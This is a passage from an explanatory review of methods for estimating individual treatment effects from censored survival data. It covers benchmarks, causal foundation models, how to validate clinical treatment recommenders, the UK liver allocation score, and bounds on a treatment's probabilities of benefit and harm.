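To estimate the gain for different kinds of patient, the analyst calculates a corrected gain for each past patient and trains a final model to predict it from the patient's characteristics. Each corrected gain is very noisy, but the average among similar patients is right. Sun and Kang (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with survival outcomes via a deep survival learner*, use one neural network to do this at several times after treatment. In their analysis of the Boston Lung Cancer Study, the estimated effect of chemotherapy around the time of surgery varied between patients and over time. Their method's estimates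 are right if its model of either treatment or survival is right, provided that it also corrects properly for censoring.

Randomized trials make estimation easier because the investigators know each patient's chance of getting each treatment. *Direct Learning of Treatment-Benefit Rankings for Restricted Mean Survival Time* (2026) uses corrected outcomes from trials to rank patients by how much survival time they would gain. The analyst still has to model censoring.

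### Treatments that change over time

All of these methods assume a single treatment decision. In intensive care, doctors may decide every day whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure. The second day's blood pressure depends partly on the first day's dose and influences both the next dose and survival. If the analyst adjusts only for the patient's condition on the first day, the second decision remains confounded. But simply adding the second day's blood pressure to the inputs would hide part of the first dose's effect.

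*Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, October 2026) extends doubly robust learning to treatments that change over time. It compares fixed sequences of treatment, such as two days with the drug and two days without, after which doctors treat the patient as usual. The outcome is the chance of being alive at a later date, such as day ten, rather than the average time lived.

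The method works backwards. One model predicts survival to day ten from everything on record by day nine. Another predicts the first model's prediction from the information available a day earlier, and so on back to the first day. On the days the plan covers, the analyst sets the treatment to the planned one. The analyst then applies a correction that uses the probabilities of each day's treatment and of staying under observation.

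The estimate is right on average if either the chain of survival models is right, or the treatment and censoring models are both right. The method allows censoring to depend on how a patient's illness develops, which most earlier survival learners did not. It still assumes positivity and no unmeasured confounding for every decision the plan covers.

### How the methods compare

*SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 versions of the methods for a single treatment decision. Of these, 42 filled in censored survival times and then used a standard estimator. Nine combined an S-, T- or matching learner with a survival model, and the other two were causal survival forests and SurvITE.

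The main test used 40 synthetic datasets, each with up to 50,000 simulated patients who had five characteristics. The team combined eight ways of assigning treatment and censoring with five patterns of survival. The assignment methods were:

- a randomized trial that treats half the patients
- a randomized trial that treats 5%
- doctors' choices, with every confounder recorded
- doctors' choices, with a hidden confounder
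- doctors' choices, with some kinds of patient always treated and others never treated
- the last three again, with censoring that depends on how long a patient would live

For each dataset, the team ranked the methods by how far their estimates were from the true effects, then averaged each method's ranks. No method ranked first on every dataset. When the team compared only the best version of each of 11 types of method, the S-learner with a survival model had the best average rank (3.30), followed by matching (3.48), double machine learning (3.98) and causal survival forests (5.10). The two best of the 53 individual versions both used DeepSurv.

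Double machine learning ranked best when there was little censoring. It also ranked best in the trials that treated only 5% of patients, with an average rank of 1.80. The T-learner ranked last in those trials, at 9.00, because its model of treated patients was trained on so few of them. Under heavier censoring, methods built on survival models ranked ahead of double machine learning. In scenario D, where about 90% of patients were censored in most datasets, the S-learner had an average rank of 1.6 and matching had 2.4.

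But almost all the methods got the average effect badly wrong in scenario D, however treatment was assigned, so a high rank there means only that the other methods did worse. The team measured time lived up to the latest time in each dataset. This probably contributed to the errors, because few patients would still have been under observation by then.

Causal survival forests fell sharply in the rankings when some kinds of patient were always or never treated. A forest compares similar treated and untreated patients, and these patients had no counterparts in the other group. Double machine learning and the X-learner did well, probably because they could extrapolate from other patients.

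The simulation made extrapolation fairly safe. Patients whose first characteristic was above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, were always treated. In two of the five survival patterns, this characteristic changed the treatment's effect only by being above or below 0.5, so these patients responded just like those between 0.5 and 0.8. In real hospitals, patients whom surgeons never operate on may respond very differently from those they sometimes operate on.

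All the methods did worse when censoring depended on survival time, but the new censoring rule also changed the share of patients who were censored. That share rose from 39% to 88% in one scenario and fell from 91% to 37% in scenario D. The results therefore cannot show how much of the decline the dependence alone caused.

The ranking of methods was less clear in tests with real patients' characteristics. Nine datasets combined characteristics from intensive care records with simulated treatments and outcomes. On the five datasets with 53% to 88% censoring that have scores in the main results, every method's error was between 7.89 and 8.01, so the choice of method made little difference.

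The benchmark also includes a rare dataset with outcomes for both "treatments". It covers 11,400 pairs of twins, and the treatment is being the heavier twin at birth. The best methods estimated the effect on survival over the first 30 days with an error of about 7.2 days. Double machine learning, which had done well on the synthetic data, was among the worst. The twin data only approximate seeing both outcomes for one patient, because twins are different babies and one may die by chance.

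In data from a real HIV trial with 2,139 patients, the team raised censoring from 14% to over 90% and compared the estimates before and after. Causal survival forests gave most patients nearly the same estimate both times, while the estimates from T-learners and matching changed a lot. Nobody knows the true effects for these patients, so the more stable estimates may not be more accurate. Still, the difference in stability is a reason not to choose a method for heavily censored records based only on its rank in scenario D.

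### Why a stable rank is not an unbiased estimate

In the datasets with a hidden confounder, none of the 53 methods had any information about that factor, so none could adjust for it. The S-, T- and matching learners built on survival models kept fairly stable ranks in these datasets, and their errors in the average effect changed little, but this does not show that they can cope with confounders missing from a registry.

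A method's rank shows how its error compares with those of other methods, but not whether that error is acceptably small. Suppose three methods are wrong by one, two and three months when the records are complete, and a hidden confounder adds five months to each error. Their ranks stay the same, but they are now wrong by six, seven and eight months. If the true gain is seven months, even the best estimate is nearly useless because its error is almost as large as the gain.

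The average errors are more informative than the ranks, but the confounding in the benchmark was mild. The confounder was a number between 0 and 1 that affected both treatment and survival, and the formulas that generated the data imply that its average was about 0.18 lower in treated patients than in untreated ones. In the scenario with medium censoring, this would make the average effect look like about 0.65 units of time instead of 0.74. By contrast, confounding in the registry studies of hormone therapy was strong enough to make a drug that prevents cancer deaths look harmful.

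Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that each violation in their benchmark is either present or absent, and suggest that future versions vary its strength. Varying the strength would show how strong a hidden confounder has to be before each method fails, but an analyst would still need outside knowledge to judge how strong the confounding is in a real registry.

Some methods try to account for hidden confounders, but they rely on other assumptions. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) allows treatment to depend on an unrecorded factor and uses negative controls to correct for it. As with the proxy approach, the result depends on whether the records contain suitable variables.

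### Causal foundation models

A method such as a causal survival forest must be retrained on each new dataset. Causal foundation models are neural networks that researchers train once on simulated data and then apply to new datasets without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes this training as a cycle that repeats many times.

1. The computer draws a random structural causal model with patient characteristics, a treatment and an outcome.
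2. It generates an observational dataset from this model, in which the treatment may depend on patients' characteristics.
3. It replaces the treatment equation with a fixed value, as do(x) requires, and calculates the true effect.
4. The network receives only the observational dataset and estimates the effect. The computer then adjusts the network to reduce the error.

Real records could not replace the simulations, because they do not contain the true effects that the third step supplies.

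Stith and colleagues tested three of these models on data from a job-training programme, using simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. The best, CausalPFN, had an average rank of 1.75 for individual effects, close to the 1.40 of a carefully tuned T-learner, and took 18 seconds compared with the T-learner's half an hour. The other two, Do-PFN and CausalFM, estimated average effects close to zero when the true effects were large. A doubly robust learner came last of the eight methods that estimate individual effects, so double robustness does not guarantee accuracy in a finite dataset.

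#### How assumptions return through the simulations

When the designers of a causal foundation model choose which worlds to simulate, they make causal assumptions for the user. In all of CausalPFN's simulated worlds, the records include every confounder. Given only the totals for patients who did and didn't take the drug in the invented example, a model trained like CausalPFN would estimate that the harmful drug adds about 42 points to survival. Data from more patients would only make the model more confident in that estimate.

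Do-PFN's simulations include worlds with hidden confounders, so several simulated worlds may fit the same registry. Suppose that in 90% of the simulated worlds that fit, the drug adds 42 points to survival, and in the other 10% it subtracts 15. The average estimate is then a gain of 36 points. If the designers had simulated the two kinds of world equally often, the average would be 13.5 points for the same patients. The advantage of this approach is that the model can output a wide range of possible effects when a confounder may be missing.

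Stith and colleagues cite a proof that, as a dataset grows, CausalPFN's estimates approach the true values only if the simulated worlds allow identification. They also describe evidence that some existing models are biased, possibly because their simulated worlds had too little confounding. Nobody had yet published a study of what makes a good set of simulated causal worlds.

#### Censored outcomes

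By late 2026, some foundation models could estimate treatment effects and others could handle censored survival times, but Stith and colleagues' survey lists none that estimates a treatment's effect on survival from censored records. The survival models predict how long patients will live. *SurvivalPFN* (Qi, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with 20 other methods on 61 real datasets, where the model had the best median rank without any tuning. *Survival In-Context* (2026), *SurvPFN* (2026) and *SurvICL* (2026) present similar models.

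The simulations also build in assumptions about censoring. SurvICL receives censored records during training, but its predictions are scored against the simulated patients' true event times, so it needs no censoring weights. In SurvivalPFN's simulated data, censoring never depends on survival among patients with the same recorded characteristics. SurvivalPFN's predictions will therefore be too optimistic if frail patients drop out of a study that does not record frailty.

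An analyst could use one of these models as the base of an S-learner. This would save training time, but the data would still have to include the confounders.

Two models from late 2026 come closer to estimating effects on survival. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on several tasks, including average treatment effects and mean survival time with censoring. It usually had the lowest error of the methods they compared, and took about 0.02 seconds per dataset. But the survival task was to estimate a population's mean survival time, not how much a treatment changes it. Their theoretical guarantee also covers most populations that resemble the simulated ones, but not every population.

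*A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for sequences of treatments, including rules that respond to a patient's condition. The model had the lowest error in six of seven benchmark settings, but it does not account for censored outcomes.

Combining these abilities seems to require simulating censored survival times under each treatment. To build such a model for the woman with the lung tumour, designers would have to decide how many of the simulated registries should omit patients' fitness, and how strongly fitness should affect the simulated surgeons' choices.

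## Treatment recommenders built on survival models, and how to test them

A treatment recommender predicts how a patient would do with each available treatment and recommends the one with the best predicted outcome. Some are already online. This advice requires predictions under intervention, but many cancer recommenders use survival models trained on registries. Developers usually test them with methods that cannot distinguish a useful treatment from a useless one that doctors give to fitter patients.

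### From predicted risk to advice

Many recommenders build on DeepSurv (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2016), a neural-network version of the Cox model. DeepSurv keeps Cox's formula but uses a network to calculate the score inside the exponential from the patient's characteristics and treatment.

To compare two treatments, the user runs the same patient's data through the network once with each treatment and subtracts one score from the other. Suppose a woman with breast cancer scores 0.4 with hormone therapy and 0.9 without it. The difference is −0.5, and exp(−0.5) is 0.61, so her predicted hazard with hormone therapy is 61% of her hazard without it. The baseline hazard cancels because both predictions share it.

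An ordinary Cox model would recommend the same treatment for every patient, since treatment adds the same number to everyone's score. An analyst can let the effect vary with characteristics such as age, but has to choose which ones matter. The network can learn this from the data. But it is an S-learner, so the difference in scores is a treatment effect only if the other inputs account for the confounders.

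Katzman and colleagues trained the network on 1,546 patients from the Rotterdam tumour bank whose breast cancer had reached the lymph nodes. They tested it on 686 women from a German trial of chemotherapy and hormone therapy. The network's concordance index was 0.668, compared with 0.658 for an ordinary Cox model. Women whose treatment matched the network's recommendation had a median survival of 40.1 months, compared with 31.8 months for the others.

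Using trial patients made this a better test than most later recommenders have had, but the 8-month gap does not show that tailoring the advice helped. If hormone therapy benefits most women and the network recommended it to most of them, much of the gap would be the average effect of hormone therapy. Katzman and colleagues left out the Cox model because it would have given the same advice to every patient, so including it would only have compared the trial's two groups. Readers need that comparison to see how well a hospital could do by treating everyone alike.

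### Recommenders trained on registries

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model* (2020), She, Jin and colleagues applied DeepSurv to 16,140 lung cancer patients in SEER. They trained one network on patients who had a whole lobe of the lung removed (lobectomy) and another on patients who had less than a lobe removed (sublobar resection). The recommender advised whichever operation had the lower predicted risk.

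Scores from two separately trained Cox networks are not directly comparable, a problem Katzman's single network avoids. Each network learns only how patients compare within its own training group, and adding 1 to all its scores would not change how well it fits. To compare a score of 0.3 from one network with 0.5 from the other, the analyst must first convert both into survival probabilities, using each group's own baseline. She et al. write that they chose the lower "risk value". If they compared raw scores, the advice was partly arbitrary.

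They then compared patients who had the recommended operation with patients who had the other one. Those who had the other operation died of lung cancer at 2.99 times the rate of those who had the recommended one. In a second group of patients, from a Shanghai hospital, the ratio was 2.14.

The choice of operation cannot explain all of the SEER result. Among patients advised to have a lobectomy, those who had the smaller operation died at 1.79 times the rate of those who had the lobectomy. Among patients advised to have the smaller operation, those who had a lobectomy died at about 1.5 times the rate of those who had the smaller operation, a difference that could be chance. If the overall ratio reflected only the operations, it would fall roughly between 1.5 and 1.79, but it was 2.99. The Shanghai ratio was also higher than the ratios in both of its subgroups.

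The two groups must therefore have contained different kinds of patients. About 83% of the SEER patients had a lobectomy. If the networks advised the smaller operation mainly for people with a poor outlook, most of those people would have had a lobectomy anyway, and their deaths would make ignoring the advice look worse.

Later tools use the same test. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized survival prediction and surgery recommendation for patients with glioblastoma*, used SEER to recommend how much brain tissue surgeons should remove around a tumour. Patients whose surgery matched their best model's advice died at 0.71 times the rate of the others. They also weighted the patients to balance age, tumour size and other recorded characteristics. Weighting can correct the kind of imbalance that seems to have affected the lung cancer study, but not an imbalance in fitness, which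 SEER does not record.

Xiang, Fu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system*, trained a random survival forest on 3,849 SEER patients aged 65 or over with aggressive brain tumours. The system recommends one of 12 combinations of surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Among patients held back for testing, 34.9% of those who received the recommended combination were alive after 18 months, compared with 15.8% of the rest. Anyone can get a recommendation by entering a patient's details on a website.

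Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that fitter patients are more likely to get aggressive treatment and that SEER lacks performance status, so the tool may overstate the benefit of such treatment. Immortal time could add to the problem, because half the patients died within about six months, and those who died in the first weeks after surgery had no chance to start chemotherapy. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for stage IV breast cancer* (2026) explains that it could not correct for immortal time because SEER lacks precise treatment dates.

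The same comparison appears outside SEER. In *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* (2026), the disease progressed in 14.8% of patients whose treatment matched a model's advice and in 38.0% of the others.

### Why the usual check can favour a useless treatment

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 fit and 1,000 frail patients, but its records do not show who is fit. Fit patients have an 80% chance of surviving and frail patients a 40% chance. Doctors give nine in ten fit patients and one in ten frail patients a treatment that has no effect on anyone.

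| | Fit patients alive | Frail patients alive | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the treatment | 720 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 76% |
| Did not | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 44% |

A survival model trained on these records predicts 76% survival with the treatment and 44% without it, so it recommends the treatment to everybody. When the developers then compare patients who followed the advice with those who did not, they find the same 76% and 44%, because the comparison repeats the error that produced the advice.

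Testing at another hospital would not help if its doctors also prefer to treat fit patients, so the Shanghai result for lung cancer does not show that the operation caused the difference.

The check can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. A recommender that advised nobody to have the useless treatment would spare 1,000 people its side effects, yet it would fail the check by 44% to 76%. Zhu and colleagues used the survival gap between the two groups as a main measure for ranking their models, which can place a model higher because it has absorbed more of the confounding.

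*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models* (2026) compared liver cancer patients whose treatment matched a chatbot's advice with patients whose treatment did not. Within several types of treatment, patients whose treatment matched the advice lived no longer than was typical for that treatment, and sometimes not as long. This suggests that at least part of the overall survival gap between the two groups came from which treatments patients had, and doctors offer the most intensive ones to healthier people.

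Other developers compare a model's predictions with what happened. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning–Based Selection of Resection vs Transplant and Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained separate models on 3,619 Korean liver cancer patients who had their tumour cut out and 296 who had a liver transplant. They estimated each patient's survival under whichever treatment the models favoured, then compared it with the patient's actual survival. The hazard ratio was 0.46, as if following the advice would roughly halve the death rate.

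Random error alone can produce an apparent gain in this comparison. Suppose every patient has a 30% risk of dying with either treatment, and each model's estimate is 10 points too high or too low at random. The lower of the two estimates is 20% for three patients in four and 40% for the fourth. The average predicted risk under the advice is therefore 25%, so the advice seems to prevent one death in six even though the risk is the same with either treatment.

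The models also had to predict how patients would do after operations that surgeons would rarely attempt on them. They recommended cutting out the tumour for 221 of the 296 transplant patients. As a group, the transplant patients had much worse liver function than the patients whose tumours were cut out, and 20% had fluid in the abdomen, compared with 4%. The data contain few people with failing livers who had the tumour cut out, so the models' estimates for such people rest largely on patients with healthier livers.

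### Testing predictions under intervention

A better test is whether a prediction would come true if everyone had the treatment in question. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) develops such tests for survival data. It cites a review of 13 studies that made predictions under intervention, none of which had assessed how good the predictions were.

The method builds a separate test dataset for each treatment strategy, using the same censoring and inverse probability weighting as in the statin example. It then compares the weighted outcomes with the predictions.

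In the example above, suppose the test hospital did record fitness. Fit patients had a 90% chance of treatment, so each treated one counts 1.11 times, while frail patients had a 10% chance, so each treated one counts ten times. The 720 treated fit survivors then count as 800 and the 40 treated frail survivors as 400, so estimated survival with treatment is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The same calculation for untreated patients also gives 60%. The model predicted 76% with treatment and 44% without, so it fails the test.

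If the test hospital did not record fitness, the treatment would seem to have been given at random to half of all patients. Every patient would then count twice, the "observed" survival would be 76% and 44%, and the model would pass the test perfectly.

The test therefore relies on the assumptions used to estimate a treatment effect: no unmeasured confounding, consistency and positivity. The models used to calculate the weights must also be correct. Analysts have to fit these models to the test data, because doctors may choose treatments differently there than in the training data. The test data must include every confounder, even those the recommender does not use as inputs.

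Keogh and van Geloven calculate weighted versions of three familiar measures.

- **Calibration** uses the weighted share of patients who had the event, overall and within groups of similar predicted risk.
- **The concordance index** gives each pair of patients a weight.
- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. The scaled version shows how far the model improves on giving everyone the average risk.

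Keogh and van Geloven compared these measures with a simpler method, which tests predictions for untreated patients only on people who happened to stay untreated. In simulations, the simpler method made a correct model look badly calibrated. When they deliberately broke one of the assumptions, their measures were also biased, but less so than the simpler method in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They then applied the measures to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill for a transplant, within three years.

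| | No transplant | Immediate transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Concordance index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The models ranked patients well by their risk without a transplant, but little better than chance by their risk after one. A single accuracy figure for observed survival would have hidden this difference, which matters because choosing who gets a liver depends on both predictions.

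These measures assess predicted risks, but an analyst can also test the predicted benefit directly. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (2026) divided kidney disease patients into thirds by predicted benefit from steroids and compared the predictions with a doubly robust estimate of the benefit in each third. The estimated benefit was largest in the top third. This test also relies on the records containing the confounders.

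### Testing on randomized patients

Randomization removes the need to assume that nothing is missing from the records. In a trial of the useless treatment, half of the fit and half of the frail patients would get it, survival would be 60% in both groups, and the trial would show none of the 32-point gain that the recommender predicted.

Even in a trial, comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not can mislead. Suppose a trial enrolls 300 fit and 300 frail patients and gives a useless treatment to a third of each group, and a model advises the treatment only for the frail. The advice matches what happened to 100 treated frail patients and 200 untreated fit ones, and 67% of these patients survive. Among the rest, 53% survive. The rates differ because more patients are untreated than treated, so more fit than frail patients match the advice. Counting each treated patient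 three times and each untreated patient one and a half times gives 60% for both. Katzman and colleagues did not weight their comparison, so it is reliable only if the treated and untreated groups in their trial were about the same size.

With the right weights, the analyst can estimate how many trial patients would have survived if everyone had followed the recommender's advice, and compare that number with the estimates for treating everyone and for treating no one. A recommender is worth using only if it beats the better of those two policies.

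Trials often lack the patients needed to test a treatment recommender. Keogh and van Geloven note that many trials are small, have strict entry criteria and follow patients only briefly. A recommender may do well in a trial of healthy 60-year-olds but poorly for the frail 80-year-olds whose treatment is most uncertain.

Howard and Pearson (2020), in *Prognosis and Treatment of Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a commentary on the lung cancer recommender, wrote that the most rigorous test is a trial that randomizes only patients for whom doctor and model disagree. In the Korean liver study, this was 922 of 3,915 patients, or 24%. If following the model raised survival by 10 percentage points in those patients, overall survival would rise by only 2.4 points. A trial that randomized everyone to the doctor's choice or the model's would need about 18 times as many patients to detect the difference.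 Howard and Pearson doubted that even the smaller trial was feasible for lung surgery, and suggested continued study of real-world use as an alternative. Without randomization, such a study faces the same confounding as the registry.

### Joining a registry's risk to a trial's effect

A recommender can also take the treatment effect from trials, as the statin model by Xu and colleagues does, and use the records only to predict risk. PREDICT Breast, an online tool for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer, works this way. (It is unrelated to PREDICT, the New Zealand heart disease model.) A doctor enters details such as the woman's age and the tumour's size and grade, and the tool shows the chance of survival with surgery alone and the extra chance from hormone therapy, chemotherapy or other drugs.

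The calculation has three steps.

1. A model based on English cancer registry data predicts the woman's hazard of dying of breast cancer without the drug, and separately her hazard of dying of anything else.
2. The tool multiplies only the breast cancer hazard by the drug's hazard ratio from pooled trials.
3. It combines the two causes of death into a survival probability.

Suppose a woman has a 20% risk of dying of breast cancer within ten years and the drug's hazard ratio is 0.7. Ignoring other causes of death, her risk with the drug is 1 − 0.8^0.7, or 14.5%, so the drug lowers it by 5.5 points.

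Bias in the registry does less damage here than in a recommender that learns the treatment effect from the same records. If the registry wrongly put this woman's untreated risk at 25%, the estimated benefit would be 6.8 points instead of 5.5. If trials showed that a drug did nothing, its hazard ratio would be 1 and the tool would show no benefit, even if the treated women in the registry were much fitter than the untreated women.

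This method again assumes the same relative effect in every woman. If the true hazard ratio for this woman's type of tumour were 0.9, the drug would lower her risk by only 1.8 points, a third of what the tool predicted. Developers can relax the assumption where trials show clear differences. For example, hormone therapy helps only women whose tumours have hormone receptors, and PREDICT Breast includes it as an option only for them. Most trials are too small to measure the effect in narrower groups, and they enrol few very old or frail women. The method also can't be used when no trial has compared the treatments.

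The assumption also affects the baseline risk. Many women in the registry had already taken these drugs, so the developers need the trial effects to estimate what their risk would have been with surgery alone. An error in the hazard ratio therefore affects both the baseline risk and the predicted benefit.

### Choosing who gets a liver in the United Kingdom

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a model of survival with and without treatment to help decide which patients are offered a donated liver. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients largely by need. The national transplant service now offers most livers from deceased donors to named patients, based on a Transplant Benefit Score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service expected the scheme to increase the years of life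 gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The score's developers used the UK Transplant Registry to build two models, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score combines them to estimate how much survival a patient would gain from a particular liver. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to slides from NHS Blood and Transplant. The developers tested the score by simulating which patients in a separate group would have received livers.

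The score is meant to estimate the right quantity for the decision, the difference between two predictions under intervention, but both predictions are hard to get right. Before 2018 the sickest patients tended to get transplants first, so censoring patients at transplant makes survival without one look better than it is, unless the analyst uses weights to correct for this. The second model, which predicts survival with a transplant, is fitted only to patients whom doctors chose to operate on.

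The main public dispute has been about age. The score counts survival only up to five years, which can reverse the ranking of two patients.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, no transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Years lived out of the next five, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Gain within five years | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 10 |

The older patient would get the liver because the score ignores everything after year five. The younger patient also loses priority because they are more likely to survive the wait.

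Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues criticised the scheme in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (The Lancet, 2023) and called for more transparency. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes him and argues that people can judge how such a system behaves without understanding its internal workings. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), charities for people with liver disease cite a finding that some older patients below the usual threshold for joining the transplant list had a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger ones. The charities asked for more weight on years of life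 gained after the first five.

Transplant doctors in Leeds and London defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argued that fewer people died on the waiting list under the score, and that young people with liver cancer scored low because their livers were more stable and their cancer often returned after an early transplant.

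Later data partly support both sides. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates on the waiting list became similar across ages and short-term deaths fell. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the score did not create the whole gap.

Much of this disagreement is about values, so more accurate survival models would not settle whether a liver should go to the person most likely to die soon or to the person with the most years to gain. A longer prediction horizon would favour younger patients, but the predictions would be less certain because fewer patients have been followed for that long.

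The service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and a committee has since reviewed the whole scheme. Manas announced in the service's *Medical Director Bulletin* in December 2025 that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet* in 2023, will lead the changes with Lisa Mumford.

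## Whether advice for one patient needs counterfactuals

In the invented hospital data, a fit woman with an early lung tumour has an 80% chance of being alive in five years after surgery and a 60% chance after radiotherapy. The 20-point gap is an average effect among similar patients. It belongs to the second level of Pearl's framework, and a large enough trial could measure it. But it does not determine how many of these women surgery would save. Surgery might save 20 in every 100 and harm nobody, or it might save 40 and kill 20 who would have lived with radiotherapy. Either way, 80 would be alive after surgery and 60 after radiotherapy.

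The probability of benefit is the share of patients who would survive with treatment and die without it. The probability of harm is the share who would die with treatment and survive without it. Both depend on the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment, so they are third-level quantities that no trial can measure directly.

### What a trial reveals about benefit and harm

A trial can still set limits on how many patients a drug helps or harms. In the invented drug example, 25% of trial patients would survive with the drug and 40% without it. Many combinations of helped, harmed and unaffected patients fit those two figures.

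| Per 10,000 patients | Fewest saved | True figures | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live only with the drug | 0 | 750 | 2,500 |
| Live only without the drug | 1,500 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Live either way | 2,500 | 1,750 | 0 |
| Die either way | 6,000 | 5,250 | 3,500 |

In every column, 2,500 people live if everyone takes the drug and 4,000 live if nobody does. Anyone the drug saves must be among the 2,500, so the probability of benefit is at most 25%. It could be zero, because all 2,500 might have lived without the drug.

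The average effect equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. Here it is −15 points, so the probability of harm is 15 points higher than the probability of benefit. The probability of harm lies between 15% and 40%.

The true figures come from the equations of Bareinboim and colleagues, in which the drug saves the resistant patients who would otherwise have died. These patients are 30% of the quarter who are resistant, or 7.5% of everyone.

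### What the records add

Suppose the trial enrolled the same kinds of patients as the registry. Of every 10,000 patients, the registry shows what happened to the 2,900 who took the drug and the 7,100 who did not. Subtraction then gives what would have happened to each group if it had done the opposite.

The trial implies that 4,000 patients would survive without the drug. Of these, 2,270 did not take it, so the other 1,730 did. Similarly, 2,500 would survive with the drug, and 2,150 of them took it, so the other 350 did not.

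| | Took the drug (2,900) | Did not (7,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with the drug | 2,150 | 350 |
| Would live without it | 1,730 | 2,270 |
| Fewest the drug could save | 420 | 0 |
| Most the drug could save | 1,170 | 350 |

The last two rows apply the trial reasoning within each group. The drug saved at least 2,150 − 1,730 = 420 of the people who took it, and at most 1,170, because only 1,170 would have died without it. Together, the two groups give a probability of benefit between 4.2% and 15.2%, compared with 0 to 25% from the trial alone.

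Jin Tian and Pearl published the general formula for bounding the probability of benefit in 2000. The probability is at least the largest figure in the left column of this table and at most the smallest figure in the right column.

| Lower limits | Drug | Upper limits | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | Survival if everyone is treated | 25% |
| Survival if everyone is treated, minus survival if nobody is | −15% | Deaths if nobody is treated | 60% |
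| Survival in ordinary care, minus survival if nobody is treated | 4.2% | Share who took it and lived, plus share who did not and died | 69.8% |
| Survival if everyone is treated, minus survival in ordinary care | −19.2% | Average effect, plus share who took it and died, plus share who did not and lived | 15.2% |

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain why the records can raise the lower limit. Ordinary care is another treatment policy that can be compared with treating nobody. Under ordinary care 44.2% of patients survive, compared with 40% if nobody is treated, and only people whom the drug saves can account for the extra 4.2 percentage points.

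The records help because doctors' and patients' choices carry information about hidden traits. In the example, most people who took the drug are resistant and few of the others are, so the two groups respond to it very differently. If doctors had prescribed by coin toss, the two groups would have been alike and the range would have stayed at 0 to 25%. The confounding that narrows the range here also makes the registry misleading about the drug's average effect.

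The same figures limit what anyone can tell the family of a patient who died untreated. Of the 4,830 such patients, at most 350 would have lived with the drug, so the chance that it would have saved him is no more than 7%. (The true figure is 2%.)

### Mueller and Pearl's case for individual probabilities

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that doctors and patients should use these probabilities. In their first example, 10% of patients in a trial die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, they argue, everyone would accept it in the first case. In the second, people with mild pain would avoid it, and people in unbearable pain might take the risk.

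Records could distinguish the two cases. If everyone who was free to choose survived, whether or not they took the drug, their choices must have helped them avoid deaths that occurred in the trial, so the drug must harm some people. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it lived, it cannot have saved anybody.

In their main example, a trial finds the same result in women and men, but the records differ. The figures below are rounded.

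| Per 1,000 patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: alive if all take the drug | 490 | 490 |
| Trial: alive if none do | 210 | 210 |
| Records: took the drug and lived | 190 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Records: did not take it and lived | 210 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Saved by the drug | 280 | 490 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 210 |

Of 1,000 men, 490 would live if all of them took the drug, and the records contain 490 men who took it and lived, so none of the 300 who didn't take it would have survived on it. By the same reasoning, none of the 700 who took it would have survived without it, so the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

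For women, the same subtraction shows that all 300 who avoided the drug would have lived if they had taken it, and that the drug harms no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man faces a serious risk. They also suggest looking for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies the men the drug would kill. Withholding it from those men would raise men's survival from 49% to 70%.

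### Dawid and Senn's reply

Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They argue that a doctor needs to know only the chance of recovery under each option for patients like this one, and should choose the option with the higher chance. No other rule that uses the same information can produce more recoveries.

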